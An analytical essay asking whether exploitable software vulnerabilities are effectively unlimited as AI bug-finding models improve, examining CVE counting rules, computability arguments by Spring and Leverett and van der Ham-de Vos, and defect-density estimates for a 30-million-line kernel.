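# Is the Supply of Exploitable Software Vulnerabilities Unbounded as AI Improves?

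## What is being counted and what "unbounded" means

Every large program contains mistakes, and some of them let an attacker in. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding these vulnerabilities. The newsletter MTS reported in *Cybersecurity after Mythos* that some commentators had concluded that the supply may be infinite and that patching therefore makes no difference. Mozilla took the opposite view that same month in *The zero-days are numbered*, after trying the model on its Firefox browser. It wrote that the "defects are finite" and that developers will be able to find them all.

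Both could be right, because people on the two sides often count different things and mean different things by "infinite".

### From a coding error to an exploit

A bug (or defect, or flaw) is a place where software does something other than what its makers intended. Suppose a browser's routine for reading photographs sets aside 256 bytes of memory for the caption stored in each one, then copies the caption into that space without checking its length. If a caption is 300 bytes long, the last 44 bytes overwrite whatever is stored next to that space, and the browser crashes.

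So far this is only a bug. A vulnerability is a condition that lets someone violate a system's security policy, stated or implied, which is roughly what the system should let each person do. The browser reads photographs from any website, so a stranger can choose the caption and therefore the bytes that spill over. If the routine read only pictures made by the browser's developers, no outsider could choose the caption, and the missing check would just be a nuisance.

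Because the definition mentions a policy, the number of vulnerabilities can change while the code stays the same. Spring (2023), in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, gives the example of a server that looks up internet addresses for anyone who asks. This is correct behaviour if the owner meant the server for the public, but a vulnerability if it was meant for one office. Over time, faster computers have also turned encryption methods that were once sound into vulnerabilities.

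An exploitable vulnerability is one that an attacker could use to cause harm in the software as deployed, with its protections on. Browsers run the code that handles a website inside a sandbox, a walled-off process with few powers. An attacker who takes over the photograph routine controls little beyond the sandbox and needs another flaw to get out. Whether the caption flaw is exploitable therefore depends partly on which other flaws exist. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, from May 2026, explains that one severe bug is usually not enough to compromise Firefox. Mozilla rates a bug as severe based on the kind of crash it produces and generally does not build an attack to check. A count of severe bugs in Firefox is therefore a count of flaws that Mozilla presumes an attacker could use with enough effort.

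An exploit is an input or program that uses one or more vulnerabilities. In this example, it would be a photograph whose overlong caption takes control of the routine, followed by a step that breaks out of the sandbox. A flaw becomes an exploited vulnerability once attackers are known to have used it. The security writer Bruce Schneier uses "zero-day" to mean a vulnerability that nobody has published, so no user is protected against it.

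A platform is a large body of software that other software runs on, such as an operating system or a browser. A CVE is an entry in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Organisations called numbering authorities assign the entries, and many of these organisations supply the affected software themselves.

### How the count depends on the rule

Suppose the programmer believed that no camera writes more than 255 characters, and so wrote the unchecked copy four times, for the caption, the photographer's name, the camera model and the location. Someone counting faulty lines would find four vulnerabilities, while someone counting root causes would find one, the mistaken belief. If the company builds the same routine into its browser and a separate photo viewer, someone counting affected components would find two.

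A fuzzer, which tests a program by running it on very many generated inputs, might find 5,000 photographs that crash the browser. It could find more, because every caption that overflows the space is another crashing input. If the file format doesn't limit caption length, the number of crashing inputs is infinite. But they all come from one missing check, and one added line of code would fix it.

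The catalogue has its own counting rules because, as guidance from the CVE Program (2014) put it, "People count vulnerabilities differently". Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), the main test is whether a flaw can be fixed independently. The four unchecked copies would normally get four CVEs, since a developer can repair one and leave the other three broken. The photo viewer adds none, because products that share the vulnerable code share the CVE. Two conditions that cause harm only in combination count as one vulnerability, and an authority unsure whether two flaws are separate should assign a single CVE. Flaws created deliberately for teaching or research get no CVE.

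Authorities have considerable discretion within these rules. Mozilla put 316 internally reported bugs under three CVEs for Firefox 150, and it notes that some other browser makers create no CVEs for flaws their own staff find. Microsoft's June 2026 release contained 571 CVEs, of which 208 were directly Microsoft's, according to WeLiveSecurity (2026). Filtering by severity reduces the counts further. An earlier AI search of Firefox produced 112 unique reports, of which 22 were security-sensitive and 14 were of high severity, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*.

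The independent fix seems the right unit for judging whether repair can ever finish. One fix can stop many crashing inputs, but developers have to correct faulty lines one at a time unless they can remove the cause of a whole kind of error.

### Four meanings of "unbounded"

Taken literally, the claim is that a single, unchanged version of a program contains infinitely many vulnerabilities. Every search ends with a finite list, so only a mathematical argument could confirm this, and its validity would depend on the rule for counting vulnerabilities. In *Vulnerability Abundance*, Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos (2026) claim to prove it for a small program they wrote for the purpose. They do not extend the proof to every program, and they grant that developers may still be able to find and patch every vulnerability in a particular well-engineered one.

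A weaker claim is that the vulnerabilities are finite in number but unlistable, meaning that nobody can draw up a complete list and know it is complete. A browser's developers might then fix the last vulnerability without being able to know they had. Spring's case rests partly on Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computing. Under this theorem, no general procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given nontrivial property (one that some programs have and others lack). Practical work also bears on the claim, because a proof that a particular program keeps to its security policy would settle the question for that program, even though no procedure works for all programs.

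Most people who call the supply "practically infinite" probably mean that it is inexhaustible, that is, finite but too large for any realistic effort to use up. This is an empirical claim about the latent stock, the vulnerabilities present in the software at a given time that nobody has found. Geer (2015), in *The Undiscovered*, proposed borrowing two methods that biologists use to count frogs in a pond. The first, capture-recapture, compares two independent catches. If one team finds *n*₁ flaws, another finds *n*₂, and *m* of them are the same, then the estimated total is

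*N* = *n*₁*n*₂ / *m*.

Geer's figures of 41 and 62 flaws found, with six in common, give an estimate of about 424, or 377 with a standard correction for small samples. Little overlap between the teams' findings suggests a large stock. The second method, removal-capture, compares the number of flaws found in successive searches of the same software. If a first search finds 78 flaws and a second search of equal length finds 57, and each finds the same fraction of the flaws present when it begins, the initial stock was about 290.

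Geer acknowledges the weakness of both methods, which in their simple form assume that all flaws are equally easy to find. Real vulnerabilities range from trivial to nearly impossible to find, so two teams that both find the easy ones will overlap heavily, and the estimate will be too low.

Another possibility is that the stock is modest at any moment but replenished, because developers keep changing the software and introducing new vulnerabilities. Errata Security's *vulns are sparse code is dense* (2016) defends a version of this view, arguing that researchers can make a specific project such as Chrome or OpenSSL more secure by finding and patching its flaws, but that the amount of code in the world is enormous and changes fast. The relevant evidence is how the introduction rate, the number of new vulnerabilities that changes add in a given time, compares with the number that developers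 remove.

These possibilities are easy to confuse in practice. Geer suggested that a constant rate of patches for a product might imply that its flaws are too numerous to deplete. That is possible, but the same steady stream would appear if the stock of flaws were small and new code refilled it, or if the stock were shrinking while searchers got better. Separating the first two explanations requires dating the flaws to see whether they are in old code or new. Checking the third requires searches of equal capability, meaning that they are equally likely to find a given vulnerability with a fixed amount of effort. A jump in discoveries when a stronger model arrives would be expected under all three explanations. MTS describes a more telling test, which is to run the next generation of models on code that developers have already hardened with the present one.

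### Sparse or dense

The practical form of the question goes back to *Should U.S. Hackers Fix Cybersecurity Holes or Exploit Them?* (Schneier, 2014), written when the United States government was debating whether its agencies should keep the vulnerabilities they found for use against others or report them for repair. Schneier thought the answer depended on whether vulnerabilities are sparse or plentiful. If they are sparse, each repair makes everyone safer and may also stop an adversary who had found the same flaw from using it. If they are plentiful, American and Chinese searchers will mostly find different ones, so repairing the American finds barely hinders the Chinese.

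Schneier judged vulnerabilities to be plentiful, but some much easier to find than others. Searchers therefore keep finding the same ones. Heartbleed, a famous flaw disclosed in 2014, went unnoticed for two years until two researchers found it independently within two days of each other. For this reason, Schneier favoured repairing almost all vulnerabilities even though they are plentiful.

Geer argued that removing one vulnerability is a considerable improvement when vulnerabilities are sparse, say six in total, but makes no detectable difference when they are dense, say six thousand.

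The illustration removes flaws one at a time, but the picture changes if they are removed faster. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026. At that pace, six thousand would last about fourteen months if no new ones arrived and the later ones were no harder to find, which are both large assumptions. Whether a stock of flaws counts as sparse or dense therefore depends on both its size and how fast people can remove it, and AI may be changing that speed. This helps explain why two companies read similar results in opposite ways. HackerOne's *The New Era of AI Vulnerability Discovery* took the output of Mythos Preview as a sign that vulnerabilities "were always dense" and that earlier searchers had simply missed them. Red Hat took Mozilla's experience as a sign that the undiscovered vulnerabilities in a codebase are a shrinking and possibly finite pool. Both firms sell products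 or services in this area, and neither reading follows from the number of vulnerabilities found alone.

The answer affects how organisations should spend their security budgets. Rescorla (2004), in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?*, asked whether finding flaws is worth the cost. According to Spring, if few vulnerabilities remain, it is reasonable to invest in finding and removing them, and patching might one day be nearly done. If many remain and always will, the money is better spent on getting patches to users quickly and on systems that contain the damage when an attacker gets in. Geer mentions the more radical option of skipping patching and replacing software so often that attackers face a moving target. An organisation can divide its budget, and Mozilla both hunts for bugs and maintains sandboxes, but the right division depends on whether the supply of vulnerabilities can run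 out.

### The argument for an unbounded supply

People usually assert the unbounded supply in a sentence. Spelled out, the argument needs something like these premises:

1. Large platforms hold very many flaws.
2. More capable searchers find more of them.
3. New flaws replace those that developers fix.
4. New kinds of flaw keep appearing.
5. Enough of the flaws are exploitable to matter to an attacker.

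The conclusion is that each more capable AI model will find many more exploitable vulnerabilities in a large platform, with no end in sight.

Premises 1 and 2 alone are not enough to establish the conclusion. If only those two hold, searchers will find many flaws, perhaps in several waves, and then fewer as developers repair what is reported. Premise 2 even counts against the conclusion when defenders have the same model, since a searcher that misses fewer flaws leaves fewer behind. The supply continues only if premise 3 or premise 4 also holds at a sufficient rate, because a few new flaws a month would not make up for the removal of hundreds. Mozilla rejects premise 4, at least for software that people have designed to be understood.

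Without premise 5, the conclusion would be only that the supply of bugs is endless, and attackers could still run short of bugs they can use.

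## Whether a program can contain infinitely many vulnerabilities

Spring argued from the theory of computing that there are always more vulnerabilities to find. Three years later Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos published a program built to contain an infinite number of them. Both arguments are partly right, but neither shows that an ordinary, unmodified program contains infinitely many vulnerabilities.

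### Vulnerabilities as states of a machine

Spring starts with the Turing machine, a model of computing that the mathematician Alan Turing described in 1936. It has a paper tape divided into squares and a head that reads one square at a time. The head follows a finite list of rules to write a stroke, erase one, or move left or right. Every ordinary program has an equivalent Turing machine. The tape never runs out, which is the important difference from a real computer.

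In this argument, a state is a snapshot of the whole computation, including everything on the tape. Some states violate the security policy. In the photograph example, one such state occurs when a 300-byte caption has overwritten the 44 bytes next to its space. A 301-byte caption produces a different state but no new flaw, so Spring treats a vulnerability as a set of states that violate the policy in the same way.

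Spring then imagines a function *v*(*m*, *n*, *i*), which equals 1 if state *i* is secure when machine *m* runs on input *n*, and 2 if it is not. Anyone who could compute *v* for all programs could find every vulnerable state in any of them. He argues that nobody can compute *v* for all programs, because doing so would solve the halting problem.

The halting problem is to decide, for any program and input, whether the program eventually stops. Turing proved that no program can always do this. Suppose a program H could. Someone could then write a second program, D, that runs H on D's own code and does the opposite, looping forever if H outputs "stops" and stopping if H outputs "runs forever". H would be wrong about D either way, so H cannot exist.

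Spring argues that anyone who could compute *v* would know whether the machine halts, because defining *v* requires knowing which states there are to label. The machine halts if there is a last state and doesn't if the states go on forever.

The conclusion is right, but this step is shaky because the difficulty comes entirely from knowing how many states there are, which has nothing to do with security. A simpler argument works. We can take any program that only does arithmetic and add a final line that publishes the user's password. The new program violates the security policy if and only if the arithmetic finishes. A tool that could correctly judge whether every program is secure would therefore solve the halting problem for every arithmetic program.

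Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this result to all nontrivial properties of what programs do. "Never publishes the password" is such a property. The theorem covers a program's behaviour, not its text, so a computer can still decide whether a program has more than a hundred lines.

### From "undecidable" to "infinitely many"

Spring concludes that any modern deployed software always contains more undiscovered vulnerabilities. This does not follow from the theorem, which implies only that every general checking method fails on some program, not that there is a single program on which every method fails. For any single program, either a procedure that always prints "secure" or one that always prints "insecure" gives the right answer, although we may not know which.

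Böhme (2024), in *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening*, argues that for every security tool there is some flaw it would miss. Even if that is true, a particular program may contain only a few flaws or none. Böhme's conclusion is weaker than Spring's: people must in general assume that any sufficiently large system contains exploitable flaws. He also points out that theoretical limits have never stopped progress in practice, because a tool can be useful even if it reports some flaws that don't exist or misses some that do. Spring himself cites an analysis of 1,100 Android applications in which 22% of the nontrivial methods (the separate routines that make up a program) had at least one decidable property.

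Some programs cannot be proved secure even if they are. For example, a program could search for a contradiction in the standard axioms of mathematics and publish a password if it finds one. If the axioms are consistent, the program is secure, but by Gödel's incompleteness theorems nobody can prove this from those axioms alone. A browser could in principle contain code like this, but it would be surprising to find it in a routine for reading photographs.

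Spring also wrongly equates "undecidable" with "uncountable". A set is countable if a single list, possibly an endless one, can include every member, and uncountable if no list can. If vulnerabilities were uncountable, every list would leave some out. But the set of programs that halt is undecidable and still countable. Running all possible programs a little at a time, and writing down each one that stops, would eventually list every program that halts. The set is undecidable because no general method can tell whether a program that has not yet appeared on the list ever will.

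Spring also offers a test, under which vulnerabilities are uncountable if their number and the number of states each one covers are both unlimited. The positive whole numbers are a counterexample. If we group them by how many times they can be divided evenly by 2, we get infinitely many groups with infinitely many numbers in each, yet we can still number the groups 0, 1, 2 and so on. If we count vulnerabilities by independent fixes, they cannot be uncountable, because each fix is a finite piece of text and there are only countably many of those.

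The most serious gap in Spring's argument is that it establishes the number of states, not the number of vulnerabilities. Infinitely many bad states can share one cause and one fix, as the overlong captions do. Spring says he will make the assumptions most favourable to his opponents by counting all equivalent exploitable crashes as one vulnerability, but he does not apply that rule in the argument that follows.

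### Real computers have finite memory

One objection to the model is that no real computer has an endless tape. Spring replies that almost all modern software has a network connection or a person at a keyboard, through which it can keep reading and writing indefinitely. Bandwidth limits the speed but not the total. This is a reasonable defence of the model if something at the other end stores what the program sends, since a computer with fixed memory that only receives a long stream still has finitely many states. But a longer tape adds inputs and states without changing the code, so it does not follow that there are more things to fix.

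For a computer with no such connection, Spring concedes that the vulnerabilities are "not technically infinite" but argues that this makes no practical difference. He assumes that a program can use 3.5 GB of a 4 GB memory, which gives it about 10 to the power of 8.4 billion possible states. Cryptographers consider 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷, already too many to search. Even if logicians could replace every kilobyte of memory with a single statement about its contents, Spring calculates that they would still face about 10 to the power of 1,028,912 combinations of statements.

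This is a good argument against inspecting states one at a time, but people who check programs rarely need to do that. In Spring's own example, a loop over one kilobyte of numbers can produce 2⁸¹⁹² memory states, but one logical sentence of about two dozen characters can describe them all. The length check for captions works the same way. We can therefore infer very little about the number of vulnerabilities from the number of states.

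A C program that reads one byte and discards it has no input validation to get wrong, however much memory the computer has. It is a counterexample to Spring's claim that any system written in a language as expressive as a Turing machine has undiscovered errors in how it validates input, because C is such a language.

He also offers a more concrete reason to expect flaws. An operating system cannot predict when a program will stop, so it cannot predict how much memory the program will need. It allocates memory on request and relies on programs to stay within their allocation, which they sometimes fail to do, as with Heartbleed. This may explain why memory errors are so common. But a simple length check would have prevented Heartbleed without predicting when a program halts.

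### Why "dense" is only a metaphor

In mathematics, an ordered set is dense if there is another member between any two. Fractions are dense, but whole numbers aren't, since there is none between 2 and 3. Spring tried to apply this idea to vulnerabilities and found that it doesn't fit, because they have no natural order.

He first gave each state a score between 0 and 1 for how well it meets the security policy, but one vulnerability covers many states, so the scores don't show how many vulnerabilities there are. He then scored sets of states by the proportion that are secure. Whether those scores are dense depends on whether there are infinitely many vulnerable states, which is close to his original question. He ended up with the everyday meaning of "dense", that there will always be another vulnerability. The whole numbers fit that meaning, since there is always another one, but they are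 not dense in the mathematical sense. Geer's meaning is looser still, since he would call a large but finite stock of vulnerabilities dense if fixing one made no detectable difference.

### The Vulnerability Factory

Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos thought that undecidability ruled out settling the question by observation, so they wrote a program whose flaws are in plain view. The Vulnerability Factory is 622 lines of C, intended for teaching. It begins with eleven functions, each written to contain a different classic flaw. Whenever someone runs it, it reads a number *n* from a file, writes a new module of C code, compiles the module and adds one to *n*. Module *n* contains five flaws:

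- a copy of the user's input, with no length check, into a space of 16 + *n* bytes;
- a format-string flaw, in which the program treats the user's input as formatting instructions and so lets an attacker read or alter memory;
- a sum that exceeds the largest integer the program can store if the user's number is greater than *n*;
- a read from a block of 8 + *n* bytes that the program has already released;
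- a system command that includes the user's input without checking it.

After *k* runs there are 11 + 5*k* flaws. This total exceeds any limit *C* once *k* is greater than (*C* − 11)/5, so it passes a million after 199,998 runs. The set of flaws the Factory can produce is therefore infinite, and it is countable because the flaws can be numbered by module and position.

The proof also requires the flaws to be distinct, a test it bases on the rules of the CVE catalogue. The paper calls a flaw "CVE-assignable" if it belongs to a recognised kind, sits in an identifiable component and can be fixed independently. Each module is a separate library, so repairing the 23-byte space in module 7 does not fix the 58-byte space in module 42.

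They add that critics cannot refute the result by disqualifying a few flaws, since an infinite set minus a finite one is still infinite. Rejecting one of the five kinds altogether would still leave 4*k* flaws after *k* runs.

The source code shows that the proof needs this allowance. The program never calls two of the eleven original functions because they would probably crash it, and a third only prints the name of the file it would have opened. The Factory reads at most 4,095 characters of input, so from module 4,080 onwards the space can hold any input it receives. It always passes the number 42 to the sum, which therefore stops overflowing at module 42. So when the Factory runs its own modules, two of the five kinds of flaw work in only finitely many of them. The format-string flaw continues forever, but its function is the same in every module apart from its name, which weakens the paper's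 claim that every flaw needs its own exploit.

### The objections its authors foresee

Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos answer several objections, including that the unchecked copies all have the same root cause and should count once. They reply that the catalogue distinguishes components, and that the encryption libraries OpenSSL and LibreSSL routinely get separate CVEs for structurally identical bugs. This is a fair answer for modules that already exist. But a developer can prevent all the flaws in future modules by deleting the function that writes those modules, so if flaws count separately only when they can be fixed independently, the infinite number of future flaws counts as one.

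The paper responds to the complaint that its flaws were planted on purpose by arguing that the size of a set does not depend on where its members came from, and that the CVE system does not distinguish accidental from deliberate vulnerabilities. The first point is correct, but the second is wrong. The CVE Program's *CNA Operational Rules 4.1.0*, in force when the paper was published, already denied CVEs to flaws made for teaching or research, and the Factory's code opens with a comment that it is for educational purposes only. The catalogue would therefore not accept the flaws the paper counts. This does not refute the theorem, because none of the paper's three conditions for calling a flaw "CVE-assignable" concerns intent. Nor should the exclusion count for much against the paper, since a planted flaw can do as much harm as an accidental one.

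They also acknowledge that C's ordinary integers have a maximum, which would stop the Factory at about 10.7 billion vulnerabilities. They reply that the proof is about a Turing machine with an unlimited counter, and that a programmer could easily give the C version larger integers. They add that 10.7 billion vulnerabilities is already far more than anyone could manage.

The most important objection is that the program as submitted contains only eleven vulnerabilities. Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos respond that vulnerabilities lie in the paths a program takes when it runs as well as in its source code, and that the Factory in effect takes itself as input. This reasoning is too broad, because it implies that a text editor contains every vulnerability that anyone could type with it. It seems more natural to say that each run creates a larger program. The series of programs is endless, but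 the program after *k* runs has only *k* extra modules and a finite number of flaws.

### A bound for code that stays the same

Suppose instead that nobody changes the code. If no two vulnerabilities share a line that needs repair, a program of *n* lines has at most *n* vulnerabilities, because each one needs at least one line of its own. The original Factory could have at most 622 vulnerabilities.

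Repairs may overlap, however. One vulnerability might require changes to lines 10 and 20, and another to lines 20 and 30. We can then identify each vulnerability with the set of lines that developers have to change. A program of n lines has 2ⁿ − 1 nonempty sets of lines, which is seven for a three-line program and about 10¹⁸⁷ for the Factory. The second number is too large to be a useful estimate, but it is finite.

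This calculation treats two vulnerabilities as one if fixing them requires changes to exactly the same lines. The bound makes sense only if a fix has to remove the cause. Otherwise, a developer could patch the photograph routine by rejecting captions of exactly 300 bytes, then captions of exactly 301 bytes, and so on, and counting these independent patches would give infinitely many vulnerabilities for one missing check. Counting lines also makes the result depend on layout, since a programmer can put two unchecked copies on one line. Counting individual instructions avoids this problem and still gives a finite limit.

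The bound leaves out some real vulnerabilities, because the flaw is often missing code, such as the missing length check. If we also allow repairs in the *n* + 1 gaps before, between and after the lines, there are 2*n* + 1 places for a repair, and the limit remains finite. But some omissions, such as never encrypting stored data, have no particular place in the code. The list of protections that a program lacks has no natural end, and only a security policy can make some of these omissions count as vulnerabilities.

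Configuration creates a similar problem. The CVE Program tells its numbering authorities to treat insecure default settings as vulnerabilities. We could include the settings file in the line count, but each installation's owner may choose different settings, so a limit for the software as shipped does not apply to every system that runs it.

Policies can also change while the code stays the same. The CVE Program allows authorities to recognise new vulnerabilities when attitudes shift, as they have towards protocols that send data unencrypted. Böhme describes an image editor that Google introduced with Android 9 in 2018. When users cropped a picture, the editor marked the unwanted part as cropped but left the data in the file. Researchers pointed this out in 2023, by which time people might have shared pictures of credit cards believing that they had cut off the numbers. He also mentions Spectre,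 an attack that uses small differences in timing. It broke a confidentiality guarantee that researchers had mathematically proved for the operating-system core seL4. The limit on repairs to the code still holds under any single policy, but it does not restrict how often the same line can turn out to be wrong for a new reason over time.

### Which meanings of "unbounded" survive

Neither argument supports the literal claim that one unchanged program can contain infinitely many vulnerabilities. The count can be infinite only if one counts symptoms separately, lets the program grow, or keeps revising the policy.

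Spring's argument supports the claim that vulnerabilities are unlistable, in the sense that no general method can certify for every program that a list of its vulnerabilities is complete. Böhme's examples strengthen this claim, since nobody can list violations of a policy that nobody has thought of yet. A proof may still establish whether the list is complete for a particular program under a particular policy. Spring goes further and calls the supply "essentially unlimited in practice", which is the claim that it is inexhaustible. His evidence is the number of states a program can be in, but that number doesn't determine how many vulnerabilities the program has, since a program with 4 GB of memory could have six or six thousand.

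The Factory shows that the set of vulnerabilities in all possible programs is infinite, although people have written only finitely many programs. It is more interesting as a toy model of a replenished supply. Each run adds five flaws, so the stock grows without limit if developers fix four per run and eventually runs out if they fix six. For a real browser or operating system, the rates at which flaws are added and fixed have to be measured.

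## Estimating vulnerabilities from lines of code

Nobody can count all the vulnerabilities in an operating system, so people estimate the number from its size. The system has tens of millions of lines, programmers make mistakes at a roughly known rate, and some of those mistakes are security flaws. The estimate multiplies the three:

vulnerabilities = thousands of lines × flaws per thousand lines × share of flaws that are vulnerabilities.

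Defect density is the number of flaws per thousand lines of code (KLOC), and vulnerability density is the number of vulnerabilities per KLOC.

### A kernel of 30 million lines

Geer made an estimate of this kind in a 2019 column for USENIX. He assumed 40 flaws per thousand lines of code, based on an old rule of thumb of 25 to 50. For vulnerabilities, he used 0.1 per thousand lines, which Chris Wysopal of Veracode said is the rate the company finds when it scans its customers' software. At those rates, one flaw in 400 would be a vulnerability.

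Vincent Danen of Red Hat says the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, has roughly 30 million lines of code. At that size, Geer's figures would imply 1.2 million flaws and 3,000 vulnerabilities. TechSpot gives a count of around 40 million lines, which would imply 1.6 million flaws and 4,000 vulnerabilities.

Geer describes one school of thought that treats every bug as a vulnerability until someone proves otherwise, and another that holds that only a small fraction are. He assumed a small fraction but conceded that this may not be the cautious choice. If every bug counts, the kernel has 1.2 million vulnerabilities, 400 times as many as under his assumption.

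Whether the supply is "practically infinite" depends on this choice. If no new vulnerabilities were introduced, fixing 3,000 at Mozilla's April 2026 rate of 423 a month would take about seven months, while fixing 1.2 million would take about 236 years.

It is sensible for a developer who can't tell which bugs are dangerous to treat every bug as a vulnerability until it is shown to be harmless. But this precaution doesn't imply that all 1.2 million flaws would let an attacker in. For example, a misspelled error message is a bug that nobody can use to break into a computer.

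The smaller estimate of 3,000 depends entirely on what Veracode finds in its customers' software, because the 40 cancels out (40 × 0.25% = 0.1). That software may have little in common with a kernel. Geer himself rounded the share up from 0.25% to 1%, which gives 12,000. Reported kernel vulnerabilities already exceed 3,000, since TechSpot's average of about 500 per release from version 6.9 to 6.19 comes to about 5,500.

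### Where the defect densities come from

Geer notes that the rule of thumb of 25 to 50 came from products that companies shipped in bulk after a defined build process, not from web applications that change continuously. Other common figures are based on different kinds of software, stages of testing and definitions of a defect.

Steve McConnell's programming handbook *Code Complete* is an often-quoted source of defect rates. *Defects Density*, a set of lecture slides by Bugayenko, quotes the 2004 edition as giving an industry average of 1 to 25 errors per 1,000 lines of code in delivered software. The blog post *Bugs per lines of code* (2007) gives McConnell's average as 15 to 50. Both repeat his figures for Microsoft, which were 10 to 20 defects per 1,000 lines during in-house testing and 0.5 in the released product. At those rates, 30 million lines would contain 300,000 to 600,000 defects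 during testing and 15,000 at release.

Some of the highest numbers count flaws that developers have already removed. Bugayenko quotes Richard Cobb and Harlan Mills, who wrote in 1990 that normal development might involve 20 to 60 fixes per KLOC. That figure helps show how often programmers make mistakes, but a fixed flaw is no use to an attacker. Bugayenko's blog post also gives rates as low as 3 per KLOC during testing for cleanroom development, a stricter method that Mills promoted.

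eWeek attributes to the Sustainable Computing Consortium the statement that there can be "as many as" 20 to 30 bugs per KLOC, which is an upper figure and not an average. A teaching slide from Hofstra University's *Software Engineering* gives 25 for standard software, 2 for good software and less than 0.1 for the Space Shuttle. Choosing between the first and last of these changes the estimate by a factor of more than 250.

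Static analysers, which examine code for suspicious patterns without running it, produce another kind of count. According to Route Fifty's *Linux leads in open-source quality, but risky defects lurk* (2013), the company Coverity used one on 850 million lines from more than 300 open-source projects and consistently found fewer than 1.0 defects per thousand lines in Linux. At that density, 30 million lines would contain fewer than 30,000 defects of the kinds the analyser can recognise, compared with 1.2 million on Geer's figure.

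Studies also differ in how they calculate defects per line of code. *Quality of Open Source Systems from Product Metrics Perspective* (2015) describes two earlier studies, one that divided the defects from all releases by the size of the last release, and another that divided by the number of lines changed between releases. The second method would give a much lower defect density for a program that developers have rewritten several times.

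### What share of defects are vulnerabilities

Two often-cited estimates of the share of software defects that are vulnerabilities began as assumptions. Gary McGraw supposed 5% for the sake of argument, and Ross Anderson assumed 1%. Alhazmi, Malaiya and Ray, in *Security Vulnerabilities in Software Systems* (2005), compared these guesses with records for five versions of Windows and two of Red Hat Linux and concluded that the share is often between 1% and 5%.

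Only three of the seven systems fall within this range. The ratio of vulnerabilities to defects was 5.63% for Red Hat Linux 6.2, 0.27% for Windows 2000 and 0.08% for Windows XP. The XP figure is misleadingly low because it compares the vulnerabilities known by January 2005 with 106,500 defects reported in a test version before release.

The share of defects that are vulnerabilities also depends on how many ordinary bugs were recorded. Red Hat Linux 7.1 and Windows 2000 had similar vulnerability densities, 0.0055 and 0.0049 per KLOC, but Red Hat's share was 16 times as high because its records listed far fewer defects per line. Its share of roughly 5% is based on about 0.12 recorded defects per KLOC, so it would be a mistake to multiply it by Geer's 40 flaws per KLOC, which would give 60,000 vulnerabilities for the kernel.

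### Published vulnerability densities

Measuring vulnerability density directly, without estimating the share, seems better, and several researchers have done so. Alhazmi and colleagues divided the number of known vulnerabilities by lines of code. *Vulnerability Discovery & Software Security* (Ozment, 2007) tracks the operating system OpenBSD over seven and a half years. It counts "detection events", each of which could include several related vulnerabilities, and reports 155 in 21.3 million lines of new or altered code.

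Blessing, Specter and Weitzner (2021), in *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto*, examined four major releases of the encryption library OpenSSL and divided the number of CVEs introduced in each by its net growth in code. *A Bayesian Network Approach to Assess and Predict Software Quality* (2016) reports a density for the web server Tomcat. A fifth study, *Static Security Vulnerability Scanning of Proprietary and Open-Source Software* (2025), ran a static analyser on about 2.9 million lines of code from three commercial web applications and their shared libraries.

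The last column below applies each density to a 30-million-line kernel.

| Source | What the figure counts | Per KLOC | In 30 million lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alhazmi and colleagues | Known vulnerabilities, five Windows versions | 0.0022–0.0112 | 66–336 |
| Alhazmi and colleagues | Known vulnerabilities, two Red Hat Linux versions | 0.0055–0.0069 | 164–208 |
| Ozment | Detection events, OpenBSD | 0.0073 | 219 |
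| *A Bayesian Network Approach to Assess and Predict Software Quality* | Known vulnerabilities, Tomcat 6 | 0.07 | 2,100 |
| USENIX | Vulnerabilities found by Veracode | 0.1 | 3,000 |
| Blessing and colleagues | CVEs per KLOC added, OpenSSL | about 1 | about 30,000 |
| *Static Security Vulnerability Scanning of Proprietary and Open-Source Software* | Analyser alerts, web applications | 1.7 | about 51,000 |

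The highest estimate is nearly 800 times the lowest. Part of the gap is real, since an encryption library is more sensitive than most of an operating system. Much of it arises because some estimates count an analyser's alerts, which may be false alarms, while others count published vulnerabilities, which usually aren't.

Red Hat Linux 7.1 had 30 million lines of code, so Geer's densities predict 1.2 million flaws and 3,000 vulnerabilities. By early 2005, public records listed 3,779 defects and 164 vulnerabilities. Either the densities are far too high for that system, or people had found only a small part of its flaws and vulnerabilities. We can't tell which from the line count.

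A plausible-looking ratio of vulnerabilities to faults doesn't help much either. Ozment cites Les Hatton's estimate that well-written code has 3 to 6 faults per KLOC. At that rate, OpenBSD's 0.0073 detection events per KLOC amount to one event for every 400 to 800 faults, close to Geer's one in 400. Yet the resulting estimates for the kernel are 219 using OpenBSD's rate and 3,000 using Geer's figures.

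### Does the count grow in proportion to size?

If vulnerabilities grow in proportion to lines of code, a program with twice as many lines has twice as many vulnerabilities. The broadest evidence for this comes from GitHub, which ran a static analyser on every change to several thousand popular open-source projects over five years for its *2020 State of the Octoverse* (2021). The number of alerts rose with the number of lines written, and a line from 2020 was as likely to add an alert as a line from 2016. OpenBSD also roughly fits. Code written before Ozment's study period made up at least 61% of the lines at the end of it and accounted for 63% of the detection events.

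The pattern is much less regular in smaller pieces of code. OpenBSD 2.4 added or altered 420,000 lines, which produced 15 detection events, while version 2.8 added or altered 400,000 and produced none. Version 2.4 introduced OpenSSL and a program for exchanging encryption keys, and Ozment suggests that this security code may have drawn extra attention from vulnerability hunters.

Blessing and colleagues report that larger OpenSSL releases tended to introduce more CVEs, with a rank correlation of 0.8 across four releases. A correlation of 1 would mean that the releases rank in the same order by size and by number of CVEs. But the sizes and counts they publish give a correlation of 0.4. Even 0.8 would be weak evidence, since four releases ranked at random would have a correlation of at least 0.8 one time in six.

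Their other test is more informative. After Heartbleed, two groups of developers copied OpenSSL and removed the parts they didn't need. LibreSSL's developers removed 22% of the code, and Google removed 70% to make BoringSSL. Blessing and colleagues then counted how many of 59 vulnerabilities later found in OpenSSL each project had avoided. LibreSSL avoided 15, or 25%, which is almost exactly proportional to the code removed. BoringSSL avoided 24, or 41%, compared with the 70% expected if vulnerabilities were spread evenly through the code. The code Google kept had roughly three times as many of these vulnerabilities per line as the code it removed.

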